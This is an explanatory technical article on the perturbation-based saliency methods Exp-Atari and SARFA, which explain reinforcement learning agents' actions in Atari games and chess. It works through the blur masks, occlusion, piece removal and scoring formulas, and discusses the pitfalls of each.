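# Exp-Atari and SARFA: explaining a game-playing agent's actions by perturbing what it sees

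## What it means to attribute an agent's action to parts of the screen

Exp-Atari and SARFA are methods for explaining the behaviour of a deep reinforcement learning agent, a neural network that has learned to act by trial and error, guided by rewards. Both explain one decision at a time. They alter a small part of the agent's input, such as a patch of a video game screen or a piece on a chessboard, run the network again, and measure how much its output changes. Repeating this across the whole input produces a saliency map, a picture that scores each part of the input by how much it matters to a chosen output.

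Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found that most methods that explain an action by the importance of input features use saliency maps. Saulières adds that the approach works only for agents whose input is an image. That seems too strict, since *XRL-Bench* (2024), a software package for comparing explanation methods, applies both Exp-Atari and SARFA to tables of numbers.

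### From a frame to an action

Before asking which part of the screen mattered, we need to know what it could have affected. A single frame of Pong illustrates this. In Pong, two paddles bat a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) introduced Exp-Atari, the first of the two methods, and described its Pong agent in enough detail to trace how the agent processes a frame.

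The console draws a colour picture 210 pixels high and 160 wide. Preprocessing turns it grey, halves the resolution, crops it to an 80 × 80 square and rescales the brightness to run from 0 to 1. That leaves 6,400 numbers. They are the agent's state, meaning what it receives at one time step. (Textbooks often keep "state" for the full condition of the game and call the agent's partial view an observation. Writers on saliency mostly don't bother.)

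A single frame does not show which way the ball is moving, so the 2018 agent has a memory layer that carries over information from earlier frames. It is more common to stack the last few frames into one input, and *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) still does this for Pong, using the standard four grey frames of 84 × 84 pixels.

The 2018 network has four convolutional layers. Each slides 32 small filters over its input and halves the width and height, so the square shrinks from 80 to 5 on a side. The result goes into the memory layer, an LSTM with 256 units. A final layer produces *n* + 1 numbers, where *n* is the number of actions the game allows. Pong formally has six actions, but several move the paddle the same way, so in effect there are three: up, stay and down.

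The first *n* numbers are the logits, the network's raw action scores. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for up, stay and down give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

These probabilities make up the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions. Some agents pick an action at random according to the probabilities, and others always take the most probable one. Both kinds are in current use, and *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* includes a Pong agent of each. The second kind is easier to study because the same input always produces the same action. For both kinds, the "chosen action" in this literature is the action being explained, usually the one the agent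 ranks highest in the unaltered state.

The remaining number is the state value, V(s), the agent's estimate of total future reward from the current state. In Pong, the agent gets a reward of +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. The 2018 agents discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a point won 50 steps from now counts for about 0.6. Greydanus and colleagues trained each agent for 40 million frames with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). The "actor" part of the network outputs the policy, and the "critic" part outputs the state value.

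A deep Q-network (DQN) instead usually outputs one Q-value per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A Q-value, written Q(*s*,*a*), is the agent's estimate of total future reward if it takes action *a* in state *s*. If the Q-values for up, stay and down are 0.62, 0.55 and 0.30, the paddle moves up.

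Most of that 0.62 has little to do with moving up. The mean of the three values is 0.49, so the expected return is fairly high whichever action the agent takes next, and up is only 0.13 better than average. That difference is the action's advantage. Cheng and colleagues define advantage slightly differently, as Q(s,a) minus V(s), where V(s) is the average Q-value weighted by how often the policy takes each action. For an agent that always takes its best action, V(s) equals the best Q-value, so the chosen action's advantage is always zero and can't help explain the choice. Subtracting the plain mean avoids this. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, also warn that such an agent's outputs encode both how good the state is and how good each action is, and that evaluations of saliency maps have to account for this.

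### Gradients and perturbations

Two main methods measure how much a pixel matters to one of these outputs. The gradient approach computes how fast the output changes for a tiny change in the pixel. For an output *f* and pixel *x<sub>i</sub>*, this rate is the partial derivative ∂*f*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>*, and the table of rates for every output and pixel is the Jacobian. One backward pass through the network yields all 6,400 rates for one output, so gradient maps take little computation. The perturbation approach visibly changes the picture by blurring or covering a region, then runs the network forward on the result. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a third family, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network by special rules.

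Gradients and perturbations can give very different results. For example, an output might rise with the ball's brightness up to 0.3 and stay flat above that. If the ball's brightness is 0.9, the gradient is zero and a gradient map doesn't highlight the ball, even though erasing the ball from the screen would make the output drop sharply.

In a 2017 workshop version of their paper, Greydanus and colleagues raised a different complaint, that gradient maps were hard to interpret when viewed over entire games. Groups led by Wang and by Zahavy had drawn these maps, also called Jacobian maps, for deep reinforcement learning agents in 2016, and they were the main visual tool available. Greydanus and colleagues explained that the gradient points towards whatever combination of pixel changes moves the output most, which need not correspond to anything in the game. Changing the pixels in that direction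 soon produces an image that doesn't look like a frame from Pong. Blurring the patch around the ball, by contrast, has a plain meaning because it makes the ball's position less certain.

The two approaches are closer relatives than this makes them sound. If δ is a small change to the state *s*, then

$$f(s+\delta) - f(s) \approx \nabla f(s)\cdot\delta$$

so a perturbation also measures a slope, but along one direction that the experimenter has picked. Greydanus and colleagues make this point themselves, and suggest that restricting the direction to a local, meaningful change is what makes their maps easier to read. They offer it as a hypothesis. Their support for the comparison is visual, a set of maps side by side, with a further comparison in their public code.

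All of this concerns legibility. A map's fidelity is how well it matches what the network's output depends on, and readers can't judge that by looking at the map. A tidy map might be wrong, and a speckled, ugly one might be accurate if the network really does react to speckles.

### The loop that the methods share

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, the paper that introduced SARFA, set out the outline that all perturbation methods follow. In practice it comes to this:

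1. Run the network on the unaltered state *s*, and record its outputs and the chosen action.
2. Alter one feature of the state, such as a patch of pixels or a square on a chessboard, to get a new state *s′*.
3. Run the network on *s′* and record the outputs again.
4. Reduce the difference between the two sets of outputs to a single number, and store it at that feature's position.
5. Restore the feature and move on to the next one.

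The stored numbers, each placed at its feature's position on the screen, form the saliency map. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing et al., 2022) diagrams the same loop, with a set of masks as input and a "difference function" that compares each altered policy with the original. The methods differ almost entirely in how they alter the feature and which difference function they use. Exp-Atari blurs a patch and squares the resulting shift in the logits or the state value, while SARFA scores the effect on the chosen action relative to the other actions.

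Perturbation adds computing time, since scoring every pixel of an 80 × 80 frame takes 6,400 extra runs of the network. Greydanus and colleagues scored only every fifth pixel in each direction, which cut the number to 256, and then enlarged the coarse map to the size of the game screen. A chessboard has only 64 squares, but removing a piece can make some moves illegal, so Puri and colleagues compare only the moves that are legal both before and after the removal.

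The perturbation loop needs only the agent's inputs and outputs. Huber and colleagues call this the major advantage of perturbation methods, because the same code works regardless of what is inside the agent. Puri and colleagues ran SARFA on a Go-playing network, the 2018 Atari agents, and Stockfish, a chess engine that at the time contained no neural network.

Using only inputs and outputs still requires an agent that the user can run on altered states to get a score for every action, so a recording of past games is not enough. Puri and colleagues wrote SARFA for Q-values, while the 2018 agents output logits and a state value, so anyone applying SARFA to such an agent has to choose a substitute for the Q-values. The 2018 method alters only the current frame and leaves the earlier ones intact, so every rerun has to start from the same memory, which means saving the contents of the LSTM or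 replaying the game up to that point.

### Names and dates

Greydanus and colleagues first presented the older method at a NIPS workshop in 2017, with agents for three games, and then in full at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning, with agents for six. They described it as "perturbation-based" but did not name it. The label "Exp-Atari" is not theirs, and its origin is unclear. Other names work better for searching the literature. Qing and colleagues use "perturbation-based saliency", *XRL-Bench* uses "Perturbation Saliency", or PS, and "Noise Sensitivity" is also used.

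SARFA stands for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. "Specific" means that a feature should score highly only if altering it hurts the chosen action more than it hurts the alternatives. "Relevant" means that a feature should score low if altering it mainly changes how the other actions compare with each other. Puri and colleagues released the paper in 2019 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020. The conference website lists it under an earlier title ending in "Focused Feature Saliency". *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2025, cites the Exp-Atari and SARFA papers as its examples of perturbation methods.

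### Why this action, why this estimate, and what would cost points

When a saliency map is bright around the ball, people may say that the agent "looked at" the ball. This can mean at least three things, and the Pong agent with Q-values of 0.62 for up, 0.55 for stay and 0.30 for down is a convenient example for separating them.

Suppose that blurring region A of the screen lowers every Q-value by 0.20. The agent still chooses up by the same margin, so region A doesn't explain that choice, though it matters a good deal to how the agent rates its situation. Now suppose that blurring region B swaps the values of up and stay and leaves down unchanged. Region B explains the action but not the agent's estimate of its situation, because the agent would now stay put while the best value remains 0.62 and the mean remains 0.49.

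A poorly chosen difference function will mix up a region's effect on the choice of action with its effect on the state's value. The Q-value of up drops by 0.20 for region A and 0.07 for region B, so a map of this drop scores A nearly three times as high as B, even though A had no influence on the choice. Object saliency, which Iyer and colleagues published in 2018, uses this drop. The two effects are easier to separate with an A3C agent, because its network outputs the policy and the state value separately. Greydanus and colleagues drew a map for each, blue for the policy (the actor) and red for the state value (the critic).

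Finding out what would make the agent score worse requires changing the input and letting the game run on, because the score depends on the game as well as the network. The perturbation loop never advances the game, so it can't show this. A blurred patch might flip the action for one frame, and the paddle might recover on the next without losing a point. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* lets the game continue while blacking out a Pong agent's entire view at chosen steps, in stretches of play from 100 to 3,000 steps long.

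Part of the screen can affect a network's outputs without affecting who wins the point. The 2018 Pong agent, for example, learned a "kill shot" that its opponent could not return. After the agent hit this shot, the saliency map highlighted only the area around the ball, although Greydanus and colleagues point out that neither paddle could alter the outcome by then. Blurring the ball in that frame changes the network's outputs, but the agent still wins the point.

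## Choosing how to perturb the state

A network needs a complete input, so removing the ball from a Pong frame means replacing it with other pixels. The agent's network also reacts to those pixels, so a good replacement removes the information in the patch without adding any.

The simplest replacement for part of the image is a grey square. Greydanus and colleagues object that this adds new colour and edges. A grey square might, for example, increase an image classifier's confidence that the image contains an elephant.

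### The blur, step by step

Their alternative follows earlier work on image classifiers, which blended the original picture with a second one chosen to contain as little new information as possible. For the Atari agents, the second picture is a blurred copy of the same frame:

$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot (1-M) + A(I,\sigma_A{=}3) \odot M$$

Here *I* is the current frame, an 80 × 80 grid of brightness values. *A* is a blurred copy of the frame, in which each pixel is an average of its neighbourhood, weighted by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. *M* is the mask, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that follow a bell curve centred on pixel (*i*, *j*) with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two grids pixel by pixel. The result shows the blurred copy where *M* is close to 1 and the original where *M* is close to 0.

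At a distance of *d* pixels from the centre, the mask has the value e^(−*d*²/50), which is 1 at the centre, 0.61 at 5 pixels, 0.14 at 10 and 0.01 at 15. This assumes that the mask peaks at 1. A Gaussian density with the same variance is scaled so that its values add up to 1, so it would peak at about 0.006 and barely change the frame. Someone coding the method from the formula could easily use this density by mistake.

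Subtracting the original frame from both sides shows what the perturbation changes:

$$\Phi - I = M \odot (A - I)$$

A pixel changes only if the mask reaches it and the blurred copy differs from the original there.

A ball 2 pixels square, with brightness 1 on a background of 0, has a brightness of about 0.07 in the blurred copy, so a mask centred on the ball nearly erases it. Pixels three steps away rise from 0 to about 0.04. About three quarters of the ball's light remains in the altered frame, spread over a faint smudge. Exp-Atari interprets the blur as adding uncertainty about position, which fits this example because the altered frame still shows roughly where the ball is.

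Blurring a large uniform block softens only its edges. Deep inside the block, every neighbour has the same brightness, so the average equals the original. A patch centred 15 pixels or more from every edge therefore scores almost exactly zero, even if the network depends heavily on the block, and a map of a large object tends to show its outline.

Empty background scores zero for the same reason, unless an object is nearby. A patch centred 10 pixels from the ball still dims the ball from 1 to about 0.87, so the bright spot on the finished map is larger than the ball.

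### Painting over a patch or an object

Occlusion replaces every pixel in a square patch with one fixed colour. The table compares occlusion with the blur for a ball of brightness 1 on a background of 0.

| Perturbation | Small ball | Middle of a large bright block | Empty background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Fades to a faint smudge | No change | No change |
| Black patch | Disappears | A black hole | No change |
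| Grey patch (0.5) | Gives way to a grey square | A grey hole | A new grey square |
| Object masked with background colour | Disappears | The whole block disappears, if it counts as an object | Nothing to mask |

On this background, a black patch removes an object without adding anything. A grey patch 5 pixels square adds about three times as much light as the ball did. On a light background, a black patch would instead add a new dark object.

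Huber and colleagues point out that black is close to the background colour in most Atari games. They describe Pac-Man's background as black, so that a black patch there deletes objects. But Greydanus and colleagues drew their maps for Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro in green because it was easier to see against blue backgrounds, and dark blue becomes dark grey when preprocessing removes the colour. The difference between that grey and black may be too small to matter, but it is easy to check by reading the background's value from the preprocessed frame, which can then be used for the patch. Huber and colleagues also found that the choice of colour affects how accurate a map appears to be, and that blurring does not avoid the problem.

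Object masking paints over one whole object at a time. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) find the objects by template matching. They slide a small picture of, say, a ghost across the screen and compute how closely the screen matches it at each position. They then fill each object with the background colour and score it by the drop in the chosen action's Q-value. A positive score marks a "good" object, one that adds to the reward the agent expects. If masking a ghost raises the Q-value from 5 to 8, the ghost scores −3 and counts as "bad".

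The resulting map has one score per object, which suits a game like Ms. Pac-Man, where people already think in terms of ghosts and pellets. The method also takes little computation. Iyer and colleagues count 2*k* runs of the network for *k* objects, and reusing the result for the unaltered frame would cut this to *k* + 1. However, someone has to supply the templates. Anything without a template gets no score, so a network that relied on the shape of the maze or on the score display would appear to rely only on the ghosts.

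Some of their agents received extra input channels that marked where each type of object was. Painting over the ghost's pixels does not hide the ghost from such an agent, because the ghost channel still marks its position.

### Patch size and spacing

With a blur, the user has to choose how wide each patch is and how far apart to place the patches. In their public code, Greydanus and colleagues call these settings "radius" and "density" and set both to 5. The names can mislead, because the "radius" matches the standard deviation of the mask, so a patch has a visible effect well beyond 5 pixels, and a higher "density" means fewer patches. At these settings the patches overlap heavily. Away from the margins, every pixel is within two rows and two columns of a patch's centre, where the mask still has a value of at least 0.85, so the grid does not miss small objects.

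Finer maps take longer to compute. Huber and colleagues tied the spacing to the radius and timed the blur on 84 × 84 frames with a single graphics card from the 2010s. One map took 22.8 seconds at a radius of 1, 5.8 at 2, 2.6 at 3 and 1.0 at 5. Black squares took about half as long as blurred circles at sizes 1 and 2. Mapping a minute of play at 15 decisions a second would take about 15 minutes with a blur radius of 5 and almost six hours with a radius of 1.

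A wide patch can also cover two objects at once. When the ball is 5 pixels from the paddle, a patch on either one blurs both, and the map can't show which one the network needed. A very narrow patch might leave enough of an object visible for the network to respond as before. Huber and colleagues advise against adjusting the size until the map looks reasonable. They searched for settings systematically and scored each one by how well its maps predicted the network's output.

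### Earlier frames and memory

Blurring the ball in the newest frame leaves the LSTM's memory of earlier frames intact, so the agent still has information about the ball. A low score for the ball might therefore mean that the network doesn't need the ball, or that its memory already encodes where the ball is going.

This affects how to read one of the Pong examples by Greydanus and colleagues, in which the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly anything else, "not even the ball", as the ball approached. They explain that the ball and the opponent move deterministically, so the agent needs little information about them from any single frame. That is plausible, but it implies that the network has stored the ball's path and depends on it, so the map doesn't show that the agent ignores the ball.

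When an agent receives a stack of frames, a patch at one position can miss a moving object in some of them. Huber and colleagues treat the four frames as four channels of one image, so each patch covers the same place in all four. If a ball travels 3 pixels per frame, it was 9 pixels away in the oldest frame, and a blur centred on its current position leaves the ball in that frame at about 80% of its brightness. The network could still estimate the ball's path from that. Altering only the newest frame leaves even more evidence of the path, and creates a sequence in which the ball suddenly disappears. To hide the ball completely, the user has to find it in each frame and cover it there.

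Greydanus and colleagues also perturbed the agent's memory, the LSTM cell state vector that carries information forward. They shrank the whole vector by 1% rather than blurring it, because its neighbouring numbers have no spatial relation. This turns values of 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5 into 1.98, −0.99 and 0.495, making the memory slightly weaker relative to the signal from the current frame. They then measured how far the policy shifted at each moment of play.

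In Pong and Breakout, the memory mattered most immediately before the ball met the paddle. In Space Invaders the pattern was less clear. The agent may draw on its memory of the ball's path to time the hit, but Greydanus and colleagues call the result preliminary and say that the policy might be most sensitive to *any* perturbation at that moment. Shrinking the signal from the current frame by 1% as well would help test this. If that curve peaked at the same moments, the peak would be little evidence that memory in particular matters then. The memory test also can't show what the memory contains, because it shrinks all 256 numbers together.

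### Taking a piece off the board

Chess has no equivalent of a slight blur, because a piece is either on its square or not. Removing a single piece can turn a won position into a lost one. Puri and colleagues remove one piece at a time in both chess and Go.

Puri and colleagues compare only moves that are legal both before and after a piece is removed. If removing a pawn gives a blocked rook new moves, the comparison ignores them. Removing a knight also excludes the knight's own moves. If the chosen move was one of those, there is nothing left to compare, and the code needs some convention for that case. The moving piece can evidently still get a score, since their map for a queen sacrifice highlights the queen along with the rook and bishop that support it.

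Removing some pieces produces an illegal position. Puri and colleagues skip these removals, so the king never gets a score, although many moves are made only to attack or protect it. Other pieces can also go unscored. Suppose it is White's turn and a black knight shields the black king from a white rook. Removing the knight would leave Black in check on White's turn, which can't happen in chess. The knight therefore gets no score, even if White's whole plan relies on the knight being unable to move.

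*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) handles illegal positions differently. The method explains how an engine rates a position, and removes pieces in combination as well as singly. Spinnato also keeps both kings on the board, but when a removal makes the position illegal, he gives the turn to the other side. If the engine still rejects the position, he scores it as a draw, with a winning probability of 0.5 for White. Flipping the turn wouldn't work for explaining a move, because the player who was going to make it would no longer be on turn. Spinnato intends the draw rule to keep bias small, but in one of his examples White's winning probability is 0.975, so an illegal position would lower it by almost half the scale for reasons unrelated to the pieces.

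Another option is to move a piece instead of removing it. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, a thesis, tested this on 102 chess puzzles and reports results on a par with the best existing methods, with the advantage that it can also score the king. Moving the king tests a slightly different question, whether its position matters, much as blurring the ball does in Pong.

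Atari games have no rulebook to check a state against, so the problem of impossible states is easier to miss. Puri and colleagues give the example of removing the paddle from Pong, which never happens in play. The ball never turns into a faint smudge in play either. The network wasn't trained on such frames, so any change in its output may be partly due to the unfamiliar picture. Blurring makes the mismatch less obvious but doesn't remove it. Changing the game itself and having it draw the new frame avoids smudges and holes.

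### Scoring what isn't there

A rook move often works because a file (a column of the board) is empty. The perturbations described so far can't show that the empty squares matter, because there is no piece to remove. Puri and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. Blurring has the same limit. An agent playing Ms. Pac-Man may turn into a corridor because it is clear, but blurring a uniform stretch of corridor changes nothing.

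In *Check Mate*, Mücke and Pfahler (2022) tested several explanation methods on a chess classifier, not a game-playing agent. They trained a network to sort positions into checkmate, check and no check with 99% accuracy, then compared each method's explanations with answers derived from the rules. They measured the mismatch as a correlation distance, where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means no relation. Occlusion scored 0.05 for checkmate, where the answer is the set of essential pieces, and 1.02 for "no check", where the answer is the set of squares the opponent attacks, many of them empty.

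The contrast isn't decisive. Mücke and Pfahler define a piece as essential if removing it ends the checkmate. Occlusion does almost the same thing, so close agreement was likely. In the "no check" case, plain gradient maps did hardly better, at 0.92, even though they can assign a score to an empty square. Mücke and Pfahler suggest that the network recognises these positions by other criteria. Occlusion couldn't have identified the empty squares, but the network may not have relied on them.

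As a remedy, Puri and colleagues propose adding information by placing pieces on empty squares and scoring the change in the usual way, but they leave this to future work. Feng and Li (2023), in *A Computer Game Decision Interpretation Method Based on Salient Features*, report that Liu and colleagues obtained a more comprehensive map in 2021 by scoring blank regions too. Feng and Li also include empty positions among the features of Surakarta, an Indonesian board game, although their worked example highlights only occupied ones.

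Adding is harder than removing because there are many more options. A chess position with 20 pieces allows at most 18 removals, leaving out the kings. It allows up to 440 additions, because each of the 44 empty squares could take any of five kinds of piece in either colour. An added piece can also have several effects at once. A black pawn on an open file blocks White's rook and attacks two other squares. A white pawn in the same place would block the rook without attacking White's pieces, so comparing the two helps to separate the effect of the blocked file from the effect of the new attacker. In Atari, the equivalent would be to paste a ghost into the empty corridor, and a pellet of the same brightness would be a useful control.

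## Exp-Atari: scoring a patch by the shift in policy and value

Exp-Atari reduces the effect of each blurred patch to two numbers, one for the policy and one for the state value. For an agent like the 2018 Pong player, the procedure for one frame is:

1. Load the memory that the agent had just before the frame, run the network, and record the *n* logits and the state value.
2. Blur a patch centred on pixel (*i*, *j*) and run the network again from the same memory.
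3. Compute the two scores below and store them at (*i*, *j*).
4. Move the centre by 5 pixels and repeat until the grid covers the frame.
5. Enlarge both grids to the size of the screen and add them to the picture as colour.

Greydanus and colleagues define the scores as

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I)-\pi_u(I')\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(V(I)-V(I')\bigr)^2$$

Here *I* is the original frame, *I′* is the frame with the blurred patch, π<sub>u</sub> is the list of logits and *V* is the state value. The double bars mean the sum of the squared shifts in the logits.

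Suppose the logits for up, stay and down are 2, 1 and 0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.4, 1.2 and 0.1. The shifts are −0.6, +0.2 and +0.1. Their squares add up to 0.41, and the policy score is half of that, 0.205. If the state value falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the value score is half the squared change, 0.02. Squaring increases the contrast of the map, because a patch that causes half the shift gets a quarter of the score.

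The first step is easy to get wrong. *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a notebook from the open-source package xaitk-saliency, repeats the method on the original Breakout agent. Its code saves each frame after the agent has acted but pairs it with the memory from one step too early, so the network skips the frame in between. The blurred and unblurred runs share this error, so it may not affect the map much. Comparing the unblurred rerun's logits with those the agent produced for that frame during play would reveal the error.

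### Why logits and not probabilities

Greydanus and colleagues say in a footnote that they used logits because these gave sharper maps than softmax probabilities. That is a judgement about appearance, but a plausible reason for the difference is that a map based on probabilities is almost black when the agent gives one action a probability close to 1. Suppose the logits are 8, 1 and 0, and a blur lowers the 8 to 5. The policy score is 4.5 with logits, but the same formula applied to probabilities gives about 0.0004, because the probability of the top action only falls from 0.999 to 0.976.

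Whether the patch should be black depends on what we want to explain. Blurring it clearly changes how strongly the network favours the action, but hardly changes what the agent does.

Puri and colleagues write the formula with the policy π and don't mention logits. They ran the original code for their Atari comparison, so their maps should be right, but a programmer working only from their description might use probabilities and get a different map.

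### What a map costs

With a patch every 5 pixels, a map takes 16 × 16 = 256 reruns, plus one run on the unaltered frame. Every run outputs both the logits and the state value, so the same 257 runs are enough for both maps. In their Breakout notebook, Greydanus and colleagues call the scoring function once for the policy and once for the value, which doubles the number of runs. The xaitk-saliency version takes both outputs from each run.

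The number of network runs matters most for videos. Greydanus and colleagues studied their strong agents by making saliency videos of three episodes with 2,000 frames each. This took about 1.5 million runs, and scoring every pixel would have taken 38 million. The reruns for a frame don't depend on each other, so a graphics card can process many at once. Even so, the need for repeated runs is one reason *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which follows agents throughout training, relies mainly on layer-wise relevance propagation and uses perturbation only to check its key results.

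### Reading the two colours

The policy map is blue and the value map is red, so a region that matters to both looks purple. The two maps can also help show the order of events. In Space Invaders, Greydanus and colleagues saw blue appear on an alien as the agent began to aim at it. Red appeared on that alien around the time of the shot, which they interpret as the critic predicting a reward.

The relative brightness of red and blue means very little. The policy score is in squared logits and the value score is in squared units of reward, and the Breakout notebook multiplies the policy map by 200 and the value map by 100, using a hand-set "fudge factor". Comparing the same colour across frames is safer, provided that the multiplier stays fixed. If a program rescales every map to its own maximum, a frame in which no patch matters much looks as bright as one in which the ball matters a great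 deal. Printing the highest raw score next to each map avoids this problem.

Adding blue to the frame hardly changes a white ball, because its blue channel is already nearly full, so the added colour appears mostly as a halo around the ball. The xaitk-saliency notebook instead blends the frame with the colours, giving the frame 40% of the weight and the colours 60%.

### A slope, squared

Since a perturbation measures a slope in one chosen direction, the policy score is roughly a squared slope. If *h* is the size of the change that the blur makes to the frame, ‖*I′* − *I*‖, and *v* is its direction, then

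$$S_\pi \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,h^2\,\lVert \nabla_v\, \pi_u(I)\rVert^2$$

Greydanus and colleagues call the shift in the logits a finite-difference estimate of a gradient and describe the score as proportional to the squared slope. But the score also depends on *h*, the size of the change the blur makes to the frame, which differs from patch to patch. If one ball is half as bright as another against a black background, blurring it changes the frame half as much, so with equal slopes it gets a quarter of the score. A faint object can therefore look unimportant even though the network is just as sensitive to it. Dividing the score by *h*² would correct for this but would also magnify tiny, meaningless shifts where the blur changes almost nothing.

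Squaring also discards the sign of each shift, and summing the squares hides which action's logit shifted. Take three patches in Pong, in a state where the agent is about to move up. Blurring the first lowers the logit for up by 0.6, blurring the second raises it by 0.6, and blurring the third lowers the logit for down by 0.6. All three score 0.18, although the original pixels supported moving up in the first case, counted against it in the second, and affected only the logit for down in the third. The value map also loses the sign, so it can't show whether a region raised or lowered the agent's value estimate.

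Every action also counts equally, including those that do nothing. One of Breakout's four actions, "fire", launches a new ball and has no effect during a rally, but a shift in its logit still adds to the score in full. Saving the whole list of shifts for each patch, and not just the total, keeps this information without extra computation.

### Shifts that every action shares

The softmax ignores any amount added equally to all the logits, but the squared distance does not. Suppose that blurring a patch adds *c* to each of the *n* logits. The agent's policy is exactly what it was before, yet the score is

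$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{a=1}^{n} c^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,c^2$$

Greydanus and colleagues don't discuss this case, which is derived from their formula and not from an experiment. With three actions and *c* = 0.5, the score is 0.375, nearly twice the 0.205 from the earlier example, where the blur did make the agent less likely to move up. With 18 actions, the most in any Atari game, the score would be 2.25.

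Researchers already know of the underlying problem in image classifiers. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves a classifier's predictions unchanged but can give its gradient maps any structure.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) added the same term to all the logits of VGG19, a standard image classifier. The term was ten times the total activation at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. The classifier's output probabilities stayed the same, and so did heatmaps computed from them. But heatmaps computed from the logits now highlighted the top-left corner, whether the picture showed a football, a maze or a dog. Further training would not remove the added term, because it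 has no effect on the training error. Lerma and Lucas worked with gradients, but say that many of the same considerations extend easily to methods based on finite differences.

This can matter even in an agent that nobody has tampered with, because the policy part of A3C training also depends on the logits only through the probabilities. It therefore doesn't directly penalise changes in the logits' shared level from frame to frame. How much this contributes to the published Atari maps is an open question, but it would be easy to measure because Greydanus and colleagues released their agents.

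Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that tests that delete pixels measure changes in probability or accuracy instead of changes in the logits. For Exp-Atari, that would make the maps of confident agents nearly black again. A simpler fix is to subtract the average shift from every logit's shift before squaring. In the ball example, the average of −0.6, +0.2 and +0.1 is −0.1, which leaves −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. The score drops from 0.205 to 0.19, whereas the score for a shift shared equally by all logits drops to zero.

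### State value and advantage in a DQN

A DQN has no logits, so the obvious way to apply Exp-Atari to one is to use the Q-values instead. A shift shared by all the Q-values reflects a change in how good the agent's situation is, but it still doesn't explain the choice of action.

The two parts separate exactly if each Q-value is written as the mean Q-value plus an advantage. When a perturbation shifts the Q-values, each shift is the shift in the mean plus the shift in that action's advantage. Squaring and adding up produces a cross term, which vanishes because the advantages always add up to zero. This leaves

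$$\lVert \Delta Q\rVert^2 = n\,(\Delta \bar{Q})^2 + \lVert \Delta A\rVert^2$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is the mean Q-value and *A* is the list of advantages. Like the previous result, this is a derivation from the formula and not a finding by Greydanus and colleagues. It needs advantages measured from the mean. If they were measured from the best Q-value, the cross term would generally remain.

In the earlier Pong example, blurring region A lowers all three Q-values by 0.20. The squared changes sum to 0.12, all from the change in the mean. Blurring region B swaps the values of up and stay, 0.62 and 0.55. The squared changes sum to about 0.01, all from changes in the advantages. Region A scores twelve times as high as region B, although only B influences the action.

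The imbalance could be much larger in a real game. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent trained on Seaquest, a submarine game with 18 actions. The average state value was about 15, while the average gap between the best and second-best actions was only about 0.04. Suppose that blurring a patch lowers every Q-value by 0.15, or 1% of the state value. The squared changes then sum to 0.405. Swapping the Q-values of the top two actions at the average gap gives 0.0032, less than a hundredth as much. This is only an illustration, since the paper doesn't report how the values respond to a blur, but it shows how a patch that flips the agent's action could be invisible on the map.

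Wang and colleagues' dueling network estimates the state value and the action advantages in separate streams, then combines them into Q-values. They drew gradient maps of both streams for the racing game Enduro. The value stream responded to the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and to the score display. The advantage stream responded strongly only when a car was directly ahead. They show only two moments of one game, but the maps differ as one would expect if the value of the situation and the choice of action depend on different parts of the screen.

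For an ordinary DQN, plotting $n(\Delta\bar{Q})^2$ and ‖Δ*A*‖² as separate maps gives a similar division without extra runs. Huber and colleagues say that studies applying saliency maps to such agents often ignore the ambiguity. They also found that, compared with occlusion maps, Exp-Atari's maps depend little on what a DQN's output layer has learned. This fits the suspicion that Exp-Atari's maps are not mainly about the choice of action.

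### Scoring only the chosen action

Object saliency avoids adding up shifts across actions. Its score is the change in a single Q-value:

$$w = Q(s,\hat{a}) - Q(s',\hat{a})$$

Here *â* is the chosen action and *s′* is the state with one object masked. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Sycara and Iyer, 2018) presents the same formula as Iyer and colleagues. Both papers start from the gradient of the Q-value with respect to each pixel. Both papers describe the equivalent derivative for a whole object as hard to define, so they remove the object and take the difference in Q-value.

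Unlike the Exp-Atari scores, this score can be positive or negative, but the sign convention varies. *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (2020) subtracts in the opposite order, so in Ms. Pac-Man, pellets and cherries should have negative scores and dangerous ghosts positive ones. Masking a pellet and checking the sign quickly shows which convention a program follows.

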